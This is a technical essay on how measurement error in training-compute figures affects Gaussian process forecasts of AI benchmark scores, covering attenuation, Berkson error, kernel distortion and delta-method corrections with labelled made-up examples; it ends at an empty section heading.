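# Measurement error in the inputs of Gaussian process forecasts of AI capability

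## How a Gaussian process turns compute and benchmark data into a forecast

Forecasts of AI capability often start from how much computation developers used to train each existing AI model and how well the model performs on tests. A forecaster fits a curve to these pairs of figures and uses it to predict performance at a level of computation that no model has reached yet. A Gaussian process (GP), one way to fit such a curve, is a probability distribution over curves. Once fitted to data, it gives a best estimate and a variance at every input, and the forecaster uses the variance to calculate an interval around the forecast.

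The usual formula for that interval treats every input as exact. Johnson, Laparra and Camps-Valls (2020) point out in *Accounting for Input Noise in Gaussian Process Parameter Retrieval* that this assumption often fails in satellite measurement of the Earth. It is also doubtful for AI. In a discussion of *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Epoch AI staff remarked that data on training compute are much scarcer for closed models, especially recent ones, so outsiders have to estimate. If the inputs are off by unknown amounts, the interval may be too narrow. Statisticians have studied errors in inputs for decades, largely with medical and environmental data, but no published study seems to have applied GP regression with uncertain inputs to AI capability forecasts. The worked examples here therefore use made-up figures.

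### Training compute, benchmarks and indices

Training compute is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Small experiments use around 10^18 FLOP and large commercial models use 10^25 or more. This range is too wide for an ordinary axis, so forecasters plot the base-10 logarithm of compute. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP is at 25 on this axis, and one trained with twice as much is at about 25.3. Each unit is a tenfold increase in compute.

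Logarithms also straighten the curve. Schram, Hiller and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Performance Prediction for Probabilistic Scaling Laws*, used GPs to predict the training curves of small language models. Their output was the loss, a measure of prediction error on text outside the training data, and they summarised how it falls with compute c by a power law:

$$l(c) = (c/c_0)^{-\gamma}, \qquad \log l = -\gamma\,(\log c - \log c_0).$$

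Here c₀ and γ are constants fitted to the data. The second form is a straight line in log compute with slope −γ, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by the same factor. Much of the appeal of compute-based forecasting is that this line is easy to extend. Schram and colleagues fitted their line between 10^18 and 10^20 FLOP, and noted that the form of the law can change with the range of compute and the set of training curves.

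Loss doesn't closely match what most people mean by capability, so forecasters also use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a marking scheme, usually scored from 0 to 100%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes scores as following a rough S-shape in compute, flat while the tasks are too hard, climbing through a middle stretch, and flat again once models get nearly everything right. A benchmark therefore separates models only in its middle stretch. According to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, benchmarks tend to reach the upper flat part within one to three years. A single score isn't enough to measure a model's capability, because it also depends on how hard the benchmark is. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, at one setting scored 78% on a set of competition mathematics problems and 19% on FrontierMath, a much harder mathematics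 benchmark.

Combined indices get round this by placing many benchmarks on one scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) draws on nearly 40, and Epoch AI fixed its units by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5, at its medium setting, at 150. The index has no ceiling at 100, which suits extrapolation, but its scores are still estimates. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 153.99, with an interval from 151.54 to 158.38. That interval is nearly seven points wide, about a third of the distance between the two anchor models.

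Scores also depend on how the test is run. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran models through a simulated hacking exercise that it estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, no model finished with a budget below 30 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Two fair tests of the same model can therefore give different scores, even though its training compute is the same. These differences appear as scatter around a fitted curve unless testers give bigger models bigger budgets. In that case, the forecaster attributes some of the budget's effect on scores to training compute.

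### Which figure is the input

A regression predicts an output, y, from an input, x. Training compute is usually the input and a benchmark score or index value the output. But a score can also serve as the input when the aim is to predict performance on something else. Ho and colleagues did this with their own capability estimate C, a forerunner of the ECI on a different scale. Their output was the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in the time a human would need, that a model completes at a given success rate. They fitted a line on about 60% of the models for which they had both figures, tested it on the rest, and reported an R² of 0.85 (a perfect prediction would score 1). Single benchmarks mostly did worse, with a median of 0.62 across the 18 that had enough data. The fitted relation was

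$$\text{time horizon} = \exp(3.69\,C - 4.58).$$

An error of 0.1 in C changes the predicted time horizon by a factor of exp(0.369), or about 1.45. That is a large effect for a small error, given that the ten most capable models in the same dataset differed by at most about 0.2 in C.

A standard GP models noise in its output, y, but treats its input, x, as exact. It therefore accounts for the measurement error in a benchmark score when the score is used as y, but not when the same score is used as x.

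### The predictive mean and variance

Rasmussen and Williams's chapter *Regression* (2006), a standard account, defines a Gaussian process as a collection of random variables, any finite number of which have a joint Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. For a capability curve f, the variables are the curve's heights at different levels of compute. Before seeing any data, the forecaster describes their uncertainty about the curve's heights at 10^24, 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP with one joint Gaussian distribution.

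Two functions specify the whole thing. The prior mean m(x) is the forecaster's guess at the curve before the data, often just a constant. The kernel k(x, x′) is the covariance between the curve's heights at two inputs, and so sets how much a score at one level of compute reveals about the height at another. The most common choice is the squared-exponential kernel,

$$k(x,x') = s^2 \exp\!\left(-\frac{(x-x')^2}{2\ell^2}\right),$$

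where s is the standard deviation of the curve around its prior mean and ℓ is the length scale, roughly the distance along the axis over which the curve can change appreciably. Heights at nearby inputs move together. Heights several length scales apart are nearly independent.

Suppose now that there are n models with inputs x₁ to xₙ and scores y₁ to yₙ, and that each score equals the curve's height plus independent noise of variance σₙ². This variance is the noise term. At a new input x\*, the predictive mean and variance of the curve are

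$$\mu(x_*) = m(x_*) + \mathbf{k}_*^{\top}(K+\sigma_n^2 I)^{-1}(\mathbf{y}-\mathbf{m}),$$

$$v(x_*) = k(x_*,x_*) - \mathbf{k}_*^{\top}(K+\sigma_n^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{k}_*.$$

The vector **y** holds the n scores, and **m** holds the prior means at the same inputs. K is the n-by-n matrix of kernel values between every pair of training inputs, and **k**\* lists the kernel values between the new input and each training input. I is the identity matrix, which adds the noise term along K's diagonal. The posterior mean is the prior mean at x\* plus a weighted sum of the differences between the observed scores and their prior means. The posterior variance is the prior variance minus the amount by which the data reduce uncertainty about the curve at x\*.

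These equations describe the curve itself. A new model's measured score also scatters around the curve, so *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) adds σₙ² to the variance. A 95% interval then runs about two standard deviations either side of the mean. The coverage of such intervals is the share that contain the true value. If 95% intervals contain the true value in only 80% of forecasts, they are too narrow, even if each one looked sensible.

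As Rasmussen and Williams observe, the variance "does not depend on the observed targets, but only on the inputs". The formula for v(x\*) uses the positions of the points, the kernel and the noise term, but not how the forecaster obtained those positions. For example, two otherwise identical datasets might each place a model at 25.0 on the compute axis, one using the developer's published figure and the other an outsider's guess that could easily be off by a factor of two. With the same kernel and noise term, both datasets give the same interval. In practice forecasters estimate s, ℓ and σₙ from the scores, so errors in the inputs can affect the interval through those estimates, but the formula has no separate term for input error.

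### Two kinds of curve beyond the data

A forecast needs the curve where there are no data, and the kernel largely determines the curve there. An example with one known model is simple enough to work out by hand. The prior mean is 50 index points, the prior standard deviation is 20 points, the length scale is one tenfold increase in compute, and the noise standard deviation is 5 points. The known model used 10^25 FLOP and scored 70. With these values, the squared-exponential kernel gives the following.

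| Forecast at | Predictive mean | Standard deviation of the curve |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 68.8 | 4.9 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 61.4 | 16.2 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 52.5 | 19.8 |
| 10^28 FLOP | 50.2 | 20.0 |

The predicted score falls as compute rises, which is implausible, but the arithmetic is correct. Far from the data, the entries of **k**\* shrink to zero, so the mean returns to the prior mean and the standard deviation levels off at its prior value of 20. More data points would improve the fit inside their range and delay the return to the prior mean until higher compute, but they would not prevent it. *GP--RL--MPC* (2026), a paper on control systems, notes the same limit for any prior mean the modeller picks. Duvenaud's *The Kernel Cookbook* says that a squared-exponential kernel can in practice extrapolate only about one length scale past the data. More broadly, Wilson, Dann and colleagues'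 *The Human Kernel* says that GPs with standard kernels struggle with extrapolations that people find trivial.

The usual remedy is to build a linear trend into the model. The curve becomes a straight line with unknown intercept and slope, plus a GP for the departures from it:

$$g(x) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x + f(x).$$

Rasmussen and Williams give the predictive equations for this model, including the case where the forecaster has no prior belief about the line. Beyond the data, f still fades to zero, leaving the fitted line, so the forecast continues at the line's slope. Adding a linear kernel to the squared-exponential one gives an equivalent model. Duvenaud notes that using a linear kernel alone is ordinary Bayesian linear regression.

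The interval behaves differently too. In the pure straight-line case, with no prior opinion about the line, the variance of the fitted line at x\* is

$$\sigma_n^2\left(\frac{1}{n} + \frac{(x_*-\bar{x})^2}{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2}\right),$$

where x̄ is the average training input. Take five models at 10^22, 10^23, 10^24, 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, again with a noise standard deviation of 5 points. The standard deviation of the line is 2.2 points in the middle of the data, 5.2 at 10^27 and 9.7 at 10^30. It keeps growing with distance, where the squared-exponential kernel's stops at a ceiling. Every one of these figures still takes the five compute values as exact.

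Both behaviours come from the kernel and trend, which the forecaster chose before fitting the model, rather than from the data. Two models can therefore fit the same points about equally well but give different forecasts just past the last one. The linear trend is the more natural choice for an index without a ceiling. On a raw percentage score, it will eventually predict more than 100%, so a forecaster who wants a linear trend there should first transform the score to undo the S-shape.

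### Classical error and Berkson error

What an input error does to a fitted curve depends on how it arose. Sherlock, Boon and colleagues (2026), in *Does Timing Matter?*, call the true input X, the recorded input W and the error U, and separate two cases:

$$\text{classical: } W = X + U, \qquad \text{Berkson: } X = W + U.$$

The classical and Berkson error models differ in what the error is independent of, although their equations look like rearrangements of each other. Classical error is independent of the true value, and the recorded values scatter around it, whereas in the Berkson model the true values scatter around the recorded value, and the error is independent of that recorded value.

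An outside estimate of a single training run's compute is a plausible case of classical error. Suppose the true value is 25.0 on the log scale. One analyst counts chips from press reports, guesses how long they ran and how efficiently, and arrives at 24.8. Others working from different clues get 25.1 and 25.3. Berkson error would arise if a database had no figures for the individual models in a size class and its keeper entered the class average, 24.0, for all of them. The true values might be 23.7, 24.1 and 24.2. *Methods to account for uncertainties in exposure assessment* describes the same practice in radiation research, where researchers assign the group's average dose to everyone in a group with similar exposure.

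*Shared and unshared exposure measurement error in occupational cohort studies* notes that recorded values vary more than true ones under classical error and less under Berkson error. Stram, Preston and colleagues (2015) explain in *Shared Dosimetry Error in Epidemiological Dose-Response Analyses* that classical error flattens the estimated slope of a straight-line fit, an effect known as attenuation, while Berkson error leaves the slope correct on average.

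That second result holds only if the assigned figure is the true average of its group. If the database keeper's 24.0 is too high for the whole class, every member shares the same error, and adding more members will not average it out. Stram and colleagues warn that confidence intervals which ignore shared error are too narrow. Real compute records probably mix the types of error, since an analyst who is unsure about one model will tend to move the estimate towards what is typical for similar models.

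The compute value used for a forecast can also have an error, and this error is closer to the Berkson kind. Someone who asks what a 10^27 FLOP model will score has picked that figure in advance, and the actual training run will use an amount of compute somewhere around it.

### The delta method

The delta method translates an error in the input into an error in the output. Johnson and colleagues write the score as y = f(x + εₓ) + ε_y, where εₓ is the input error and ε_y the ordinary output noise, and then replace the curve near x by its tangent:

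$$y \approx f(x) + \varepsilon_x f'(x) + \varepsilon_y.$$

If the input error has mean zero and variance σₓ², the middle term has variance

$$\operatorname{Var}[\varepsilon_x f'(x)] = f'(x)^2\,\sigma_x^2,$$

which is the squared slope times the variance of the input error. On a steep stretch of curve a small slip in compute moves the score a long way, and on a flat stretch it hardly matters. With a slope of 10 points per tenfold step and an input error of 0.3, about a factor of two in raw compute:

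$$\text{standard deviation in the output} = 10 \times 0.3 = 3 \text{ points},$$

$$\text{variance in the output} = 3^2 = 9.$$

The result is exact for a straight line. For a curve, it is accurate only if the tangent stays close to the curve across the plausible range of the error, which is doubtful where a benchmark score starts to level off near its ceiling.

Independent errors combine by adding their variances, not their standard deviations. Suppose the five-model line above has a slope of 10 and the only uncertain input is the compute figure for the new model at 10^27. The line's variance there is 27.5 and the input error adds 9, for a total of 36.5, so the standard deviation rises from 5.2 to 6.0 points. Errors in the compute figures of the five training models are harder to handle because they affect the fitted line itself.

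## Theory: what noisy inputs do to the standard interval

Classical errors in the compute figures of the models in the training data scatter the scores more widely around the curve, flatten the fitted slope, and distort the estimated kernel settings and noise term. How much they degrade the standard interval depends on how the forecaster sets the noise term and on whether the new model's compute figure is another noisy estimate or a stated exact value.

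### Extra scatter around the curve

Suppose the score depends on true log compute X through a straight line, y = β₀ + βX + ε, where ε is benchmark noise with variance σₙ². The forecaster has only the recorded figure W = X + U, where the error U has variance σ_U². Replacing X by W − U gives

$$y = \beta_0 + \beta W + (\varepsilon - \beta U).$$

The scores therefore scatter around the true line with variance σₙ² + β²σ_U² when plotted against recorded compute. The second term is the delta-method variance, which was 9 in the earlier example, where the slope was 10 points per tenfold increase in compute and the compute error was 0.3. Benchmark noise with a standard deviation of 2 points adds 4, so the total variance is 13 and the standard deviation is 3.6 points. In this made-up case, the compute errors add more than twice as much variance as the benchmark noise.

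An independent error in the score y only increases the noise variance because, as *simulation to understand measurement error in regression* (2024) explains, it joins the error term already in the model. An error in x also makes the combined noise ε − βU correlated with the measured input W, because U is part of W. If β is positive, a large positive U makes W too high and the combined noise too low. This violates the least squares requirement that the noise be unrelated to the input.

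### A flatter slope

With plenty of data, the least-squares slope settles at the covariance of y and W divided by the variance of W. Carroll and Ruppert (2002), in *Introduction and Outline*, the slides of a course on measurement error, work out both parts. Since U and ε are independent of X and of each other,

$$\operatorname{Cov}(y,W) = \operatorname{Cov}(\beta X + \varepsilon,\; X + U) = \beta\operatorname{Var}(X),$$

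$$\operatorname{Var}(W) = \operatorname{Var}(X) + \sigma_U^2.$$

Dividing the first by the second gives a slope of λβ, where

$$\lambda = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)+\sigma_U^2}.$$

The factor λ lies between 0 and 1, and statisticians call it the attenuation factor or reliability ratio. Carroll and Ruppert refer readers to Fuller's 1987 textbook for more detail on the linear theory.

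Hardin and Carroll (2003), in *Measurement error, GLMs, and notational conventions*, simulated ten points with an input error as large as the spread of the true inputs, so λ was 0.5. Regression on the true inputs gave a slope of 1.15, and regression on the noisy ones gave 0.53. The formula predicts 0.58, and the remaining difference is due to chance. Hardin and Carroll explain that the errors spread the points sideways on the plot without changing their heights, which flattens the fitted line.

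Sample size doesn't appear in λ. Collecting more models makes the standard interval for the curve narrower, but it narrows around the wrong line. The fitted line still passes through the point of averages, so the error is zero at the average input μ and grows in proportion to the distance from it:

$$\text{fitted line} - \text{true line} = -(1-\lambda)\,\beta\,(x-\mu).$$

If capability rises with compute, the fit is too high for small models and too low for large ones. Forecasts are for models larger than any in the data, so they are in the range where the fit is too low.

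In a small dataset, it also matters which models have the errors. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) examined how errors in measured losses affect a scaling-law fit, and found that errors at the ends of the fitted range distort an extrapolation most. Errors in compute can have a similar effect. If the earlier five models, from 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP, all lie exactly on a line with a slope of 10, recording the largest model's compute 0.3 orders of magnitude too high lowers the forecast at 10^27 FLOP by 2.4 points. The same error in the middle model lowers it by only 0.8. The largest models are often recent closed ones, whose compute outsiders have to estimate.

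Hardin and Carroll warn that attenuation depends on the error being additive and independent of the true value, and that people often wrongly expect it in every case. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) gives an exception. The Chinchilla formula predicts loss from a model's size and the amount of its training data, and the paper considers recorded sizes that all differ from the true size N by the same constant c, for example because some counts include a block of parameters that others leave out. On a logarithmic axis, a positive constant shifts small models much further than large ones. The recorded sizes therefore span a shorter range than the true ones, and the fitted exponent rises by a factor of about (N + c)/N. An extra 50 million parameters would make the local exponent 50% too high at a true size of 100 million, but only 0.5% too high at 10 billion.

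S-shaped curves mostly behave like straight lines in this respect. Logistic regression fits an S-shaped curve to yes-or-no outcomes. *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation* reports that no exact formula exists for this case, but that λ is approximately right if the effect or the error is small.

### What the noise term absorbs

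A forecaster can fix the noise term at the known benchmark error, perhaps estimated from repeated runs of the same test. Alternatively, the forecaster can learn it from the data by choosing the value that makes the observed scores most probable under the model.

Fixing it leaves out the scatter that the compute errors cause. Learning it picks up most of that scatter. When X, U and ε are all Gaussian, Carroll and Ruppert give the variance of the scores around the fitted line as

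$$\operatorname{Var}(y\mid W) = \sigma_n^2 + (1-\lambda)\,\beta^2\operatorname{Var}(X) = \sigma_n^2 + \lambda\,\beta^2\sigma_U^2.$$

The two forms are equal because (1 − λ)Var(X) = λσ_U². The second is easier to interpret. Given the recorded value, the remaining uncertainty about the true input has variance λσ_U², which is a little less than σ_U² because the spread of the other models makes some true values more plausible than others. Multiplying by the squared slope converts that uncertainty into points.

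If the true compute values are spread evenly from 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP, with the same slope and errors as before, the variance of X is 4²/12 = 1.33 and λ is 0.94. The residual variance is then 4 + 0.94 × 9 = 12.4, which gives a standard deviation of 3.5 points. With the noise term fixed at 2 points, a 95% interval for a new score extends 3.9 points each way and covers about 73% of new models from the same population. With a learned noise term, it extends 6.9 points each way and covers about 95%. These results hold when there is enough data to make uncertainty about the line negligible.

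The learned noise term doesn't show where the scatter came from. Jiang and Ma (2024) note in *Prediction in Measurement Error Models* that in the straight-line Gaussian case, the data aren't enough to separate output noise from input error if both variances are unknown. Knowing either variance, or having repeated measurements of the input, makes it possible to separate them. If the learned noise term were 3.5 points for a benchmark whose repeat runs vary by 2, errors in the compute figures could explain the excess, but so could differences in training data or methods between models.

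On a curve, a single noise term also misrepresents where the scatter lies, because input errors cause more scatter where the curve is steep. McHutchon and Rasmussen, in *Gaussian Process Training with Input Noise*, fitted a standard GP to 60 points from a nearly square wave, which has flat stretches joined by steep ones. The true output noise was 0.05 and the input noise 0.3, but the GP learned an output noise of 0.16 because the steep stretches turned input errors into large vertical ones. Johnson and colleagues used a similar wave and found that the standard GP's error bars stayed almost the same width throughout.

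A benchmark score with an S-shaped curve has the same problem. Suppose half the models lie where the score rises by 25 points per tenfold increase in compute and half lie where it is flat. With a compute error of 0.3 in log10 units and benchmark noise of 2 points, the scores scatter by 7.8 points on the steep part and 2 on the flat part. A single noise term fitted to both parts would be about 5.7 points. Ignoring attenuation, the resulting 95% intervals would cover about 85% of scores on the steep part and nearly all of them on the flat part. Average coverage would be 92%, so a coverage check on the whole dataset would show little wrong.

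If the slope is constant, this unevenness disappears. McHutchon and Rasmussen observe that their method, which adds variance in proportion to the squared slope, is then essentially identical to a standard GP. For a straight-line trend with a learned noise term, such a correction changes little within the range of the data.

### Distorted kernel settings

A noise term cannot absorb everything, because input error also changes how strongly the scores of different models appear to be correlated. Cervone and Pillai (2015), in *Gaussian Process Regression with Location Errors*, derived the change for the squared-exponential kernel. Their set-up has input error of the Berkson form. For two different models whose recorded inputs are a distance d apart, the covariance becomes

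$$\frac{s^2}{\sqrt{1+2\sigma_U^2/\ell^2}}\;\exp\!\left(-\frac{d^2}{2(\ell^2+2\sigma_U^2)}\right).$$

The kernel keeps its shape, but its length scale grows from ℓ to √(ℓ² + 2σ_U²) and its height falls. The error variance appears twice because each input has its own error. The variance of a single score stays at s², so the covariance drops suddenly between zero distance and any small distance. A fitted GP treats that drop as noise. For small errors, the drop is about s²σ_U²/ℓ², which is the average squared slope of a curve drawn from the GP times the input error variance. With s = 20 points, ℓ = 1 and σ_U = 0.3, the exact formula gives a drop equivalent to a noise standard deviation of 5.6 points.

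Classical error stretches the length scale further. In the Gaussian case, the true input has mean μ + λ(W − μ) and variance λσ_U² once W is known. Classical error therefore acts like Berkson error after all the recorded inputs have moved towards their average by the factor λ. Measured in recorded units, the length scale becomes

$$\frac{\sqrt{\ell^2 + 2\lambda\sigma_U^2}}{\lambda}.$$

With ℓ = 1 and σ_U = 0.3, that length scale is about 1.15 when λ is 0.94 and 2.1 when λ is 0.5. A longer length scale makes the curve appear more predictable beyond the data than it is. In the earlier example with one known model at 10^25 FLOP, the standard deviation of the curve at 10^26 was 16.2 points. Changing only the length scale lowers it to 14.9 points for a length scale of 1.15 and 10.0 points for 2.1. These figures leave out the lower kernel height and higher noise term, which also affect the interval.

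The opposite can happen if the forecaster fixes the noise term at the benchmark error and lets the software estimate the other parameters. The extra scatter then has to appear as movement in the curve, which favours a length scale that is too short. The mean follows individual errors within the range of the data and returns quickly to its trend beyond that range.

In Cervone and Pillai's simulations, the effect of ignoring input error depended heavily on whether these settings were estimated. When they fixed every setting at its true value, coverage of 95% intervals fell as low as 4% in an extreme case, where the input error was nearly half as large as the length scale and there was almost no output noise. When they estimated the settings from the data, ignoring input error made the point predictions only slightly less accurate, because the estimates partly compensated for it. The intervals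 still covered too few true values in some cases.

However, input error doesn't always make a correct interval wider. Cervone and Pillai proved that with one known point and a target more than one length scale away, a small input error can reduce the uncertainty if the predictor allows for the error. The known point's true input may lie closer to the target than recorded, which makes its score more informative. Rahman and Taskin (2026), in *Gaussian Process Prediction under Gaussian Input Error*, extended the result to any number of points. The reduction can be tiny. For one exact score two length scales from the target, an input error of 0.3 length scales reduces the standard deviation from 19.82 points to 19.76.

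### Predicting from a measured input and from an exact one

Attenuation makes the fitted slope wrong as a description of how compute affects capability. For some predictions it is nevertheless the right slope to use. In the Gaussian case, Carroll and Ruppert give the average score of models with recorded compute W as

$$E(y\mid W) = \beta_0 + (1-\lambda)\,\beta\mu + \lambda\beta W.$$

An uncorrected regression estimates this line, and its learned noise term estimates the variance around it. For a new model from the same population, with compute measured in the same error-prone way, the uncorrected fit gives an interval with the right centre and width.

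A high recorded figure is partly a sign of overestimation. Suppose λ is 0.94 and an outside analyst places a new model two tenfold steps above the average. Its expected true position is 1.88 steps above the average, because models that far out are rarer than models slightly closer in. Multiplying the recorded distance by the flattened slope already adjusts for this, so a forecaster who corrected the slope but kept using the recorded figure would predict too high a score.

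The result extends beyond the Gaussian case. *Prediction in Measurement Error Models* shows that treating W as if it were X gives valid prediction intervals, even though the slope estimates are inconsistent, meaning they do not converge to the true slope as data accumulates. These intervals may not be the shortest possible. In Jiang and Ma's numerical experiments, using the known relation between y and the true input predicted substantially better than modelling y directly from W.

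A capability forecast usually predicts the score at an exactly specified amount of compute, such as 10^27 FLOP, so there is no overestimate of compute to allow for. The true average score there is β₀ + βx\*, but the uncorrected fit uses the slope λβ and predicts a score that is too low by (1 − λ)β(x\* − μ). Berkson error in the planned compute makes the score more uncertain but does not justify the flatter slope.

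Jiang and Ma draw the same distinction. They note that earlier work sometimes fitted models to noisy inputs and then made predictions for error-free ones, "thus changing the true notion of prediction". They wanted intervals for new inputs that contain the same kind of error as the old ones. Forecasters who start from a planned amount of compute want intervals for error-free inputs, which the guarantee for uncorrected intervals doesn't cover.

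The same mismatch appears in the kernel. Rahman and Taskin show that the covariance between two training models involves two input errors, while the covariance between a training model and a target whose input is known exactly involves one. A standard GP uses a single kernel for both, so even a learned kernel that describes the training models perfectly is wrong for linking them to such a target. The single kernel would be right if the target's input had the same kind of error as the training inputs, because both covariances would then involve two errors.

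Waiting for an outside estimate of the new model's compute would not fully solve the problem, because the next generation of models is a different population, whose true compute values cluster around a higher average. An analyst's estimate for one of these models should be adjusted towards that higher average, but the old fit adjusts it towards the average of the earlier models.

Carroll and Ruppert warn strongly against using a λ estimated in one population for another, and give an example from nutrition research. Two American studies used the same food questionnaire, one with nurses in the Boston area and one with a national sample. The variance of the differences was almost the same, 47 and 45, which suggests similar measurement error. The variance of the sums was 152 for the nurses and 296 for the national sample. If these are differences and sums of two repeat answers, λ for a single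 answer is about 0.53 among the nurses and 0.74 in the national sample. It is higher in the national sample because diets there varied more.

### Narrow ranges of compute

Forecasters often restrict a fit to frontier models, the most capable at the time of their release, because small or old models may follow a different trend. This reduces the variance of true compute but not of the errors, so λ falls. The made-up examples in the table below all assume a true slope of 10, a compute error of 0.3, benchmark noise of 2, and true inputs spread evenly over the stated range.

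| Range of compute in the data | λ | Fitted slope | Scatter around the fitted line (standard deviation) | Shortfall one tenfold step above the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four tenfold steps | 0.94 | 9.4 | 3.5 points | 1.9 points |
| Two tenfold steps | 0.79 | 7.9 | 3.3 points | 4.3 points |
| One tenfold step | 0.48 | 4.8 | 2.9 points | 7.8 points |
| Half a tenfold step | 0.19 | 1.9 | 2.4 points | 10.2 points |

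The scatter falls as the slope estimate becomes less accurate. A forecaster who estimates the noise term from data spanning one tenfold step will therefore get a smaller value than one whose data span four, and may conclude that restricting the data has improved the model. With unlimited data, the 95% interval for a new score would be centred 7.8 points too low and extend 5.7 points either side. In a small dataset, uncertainty about the slope would make the interval considerably wider, which could hide the bias without removing it.

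Where λ is known, dividing the fitted slope by it corrects the flattening on average but makes the intervals much wider. Carroll and Ruppert describe a study of saturated fat and breast cancer in which more than 75% of the variation in recorded fat intake appeared to be measurement error. The uncorrected coefficient was −0.97 with a standard error of 0.29, which implies a 95% interval from about −1.5 to −0.4. The corrected coefficient was −4.67, far outside that interval, and its own interval ran from −10.37 to −1.38. The corrected estimate is fragile, however, because the size of the error came from a different survey and the uncorrected result depended heavily on three women with extreme recorded intakes.

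Adding a second input can lower λ, just as narrowing the range does. If a forecaster includes release date alongside compute, the regression estimates the effect of compute from differences between models released at about the same time. Carroll and Ruppert show that λ should then be calculated from the variance in true compute that the other input doesn't explain. If release date explains three-quarters of the variation in compute in the case with four tenfold steps, the remaining variance is 0.33, and λ drops from 0.94 to 0.79.

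The date coefficient then picks up part of the effect that the compute coefficient loses. If compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year, the date coefficient is too high by about one point a year. The two errors cancel for a future model whose compute stays on that trend, so the average forecast is correct. They don't cancel for a model trained with much more or less compute than the trend implies for its date.

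## Theory: how derivative-based corrections work

Derivative-based corrections keep the recorded compute figures as the GP's inputs and widen the forecast interval to allow for errors in them, using the delta method to calculate the extra variance. Versions differ in whether they account for errors in the training inputs, the forecast input or both, and in whether the forecaster must know the error variance in advance.

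### From an input error to extra noise

Suppose x is a model's recorded log compute and εₓ is the error in it, with mean zero and variance σₓ². The true value is x − εₓ, and the score is

$$y = f(x-\varepsilon_x) + \varepsilon_y.$$

Ideally, the forecaster would average the prediction over every value that εₓ might take. McHutchon (2014), in *Nonlinear Modelling and Control using Gaussian Processes*, explains why this has no exact solution. The errors are inside the kernel, and since the kernel is a nonlinear function, the averaged distribution is no longer Gaussian. The delta method, which is a first-order Taylor expansion, takes the error out of the kernel. For a given curve, the variance of the score around f(x) is then

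$$\operatorname{Var}(y \mid f) \approx \sigma_n^2 + f'(x)^2\,\sigma_x^2.$$

The GP can therefore treat x as exact if it uses a larger noise term at that point. Johnson and colleagues put a plus sign in front of the error, but the sign makes no difference once the error is squared.

The expansion assumes that εₓ has mean zero at every recorded value, which is true of Berkson error. With classical error, a high recorded value is partly an overestimate, so the correction widens the interval but does not remove the attenuation.

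The slope f′(x) is also uncertain, because the forecaster has to estimate the curve. The derivative of a GP is itself a GP, with a mean and a variance at every input. McHutchon shows that the product of the input error and the slope has variance

$$\operatorname{Var}[\varepsilon_x f'(x)] = \sigma_x^2\left(\bar f'(x)^2 + \operatorname{Var}[f'(x)]\right),$$

where f̄′ is the slope of the predictive mean. Many applications drop the second term and treat the slope as known. Opinions differ on whether this matters. McHutchon and Rasmussen reported in 2011 that a full treatment brought no significant improvement, but McHutchon's thesis three years later calls the uncertainty in the slope "often non-negligible". *GPs and Uncertain Inputs through the Ages*, a set of web notes by the developer of a related method, calls its effect negligible.

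The effect of dropping the slope's variance depends on how precisely the data determine the slope. In the earlier example, five models range from 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP, the slope is 10 points per tenfold increase in compute, benchmark noise is 2 points and the compute error is 0.3 orders of magnitude. The scores scatter around the line with variance 13, so the variance of the fitted slope is 1.3, compared with a squared slope of 100. If the same five models were evenly spaced over a single tenfold increase in compute, the variance of the slope would be 21, and dropping it would leave out about a sixth of the correction.

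### An uncertain forecast input

In the simplest case, the training inputs are exact and the forecast input is uncertain. Girard, Rasmussen and Murray-Smith (2002), in *Gaussian Process priors with Uncertain Inputs*, analyzed this case for time series, where a forecaster predicts one step at a time and uses each prediction as an input for the next. If the forecaster treats each prediction as exact, the error bars are unrealistically small. A capability forecaster who predicts how much compute developers will use in 2028, then predicts a score from that figure, has the same problem.

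Suppose the forecast input has mean x\* and variance σ\*². The variance of the prediction has two parts. One is the average of the GP's own variance over the possible inputs, and the other is the variance of the GP's mean over those inputs:

$$v_{\text{new}} = E[v(x)] + \operatorname{Var}[\mu(x)].$$

Girard and colleagues expanded the mean to first order and the variance to second order. With a single input, the results are

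$$\mu_{\text{new}} \approx \mu(x_*), \qquad v_{\text{new}} \approx v(x_*) + \sigma_*^2\left(\mu'(x_*)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}v''(x_*)\right).$$

The correction leaves the forecast's mean unchanged. It adds the delta-method term to the forecast's variance, plus a term for the curvature of the GP's variance. The curvature term accounts for the possibility that the GP's variance is higher or lower at the true input than at x\*.

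For the five-model line, the curvature term is very small. The standard variance at 10^27 FLOP is 4.4. An error of 0.3 in the new model's compute adds 9 to this variance through the slope and 0.04 through the curvature, which raises the standard deviation from 2.1 points to 3.7.

The curvature term can also be negative. In the earlier example with one known model at 10^25 FLOP and a length scale of one tenfold step, the GP's variance at 10^26 was 261.5. An error of 0.3 in the forecast input adds 11.7 through the slope but subtracts 12.5 through the curvature, so the total hardly changes. The curvature term is negative here because the variance falls more if the forecast model is closer to the known one than planned than it rises if the model is equally far in the other direction. Correcting for the slope alone would make this interval slightly too wide.

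For the squared-exponential kernel, *Gaussian Process Priors With Uncertain Inputs*, by Girard, Rasmussen and colleagues, gives exact formulas for the mean and variance of the predicted score when the forecast input has a Gaussian distribution, so the Taylor expansion isn't needed. The distribution of the predicted score is still not Gaussian, so an interval of two standard deviations either side of the mean remains an approximation.

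### Uncertain training inputs

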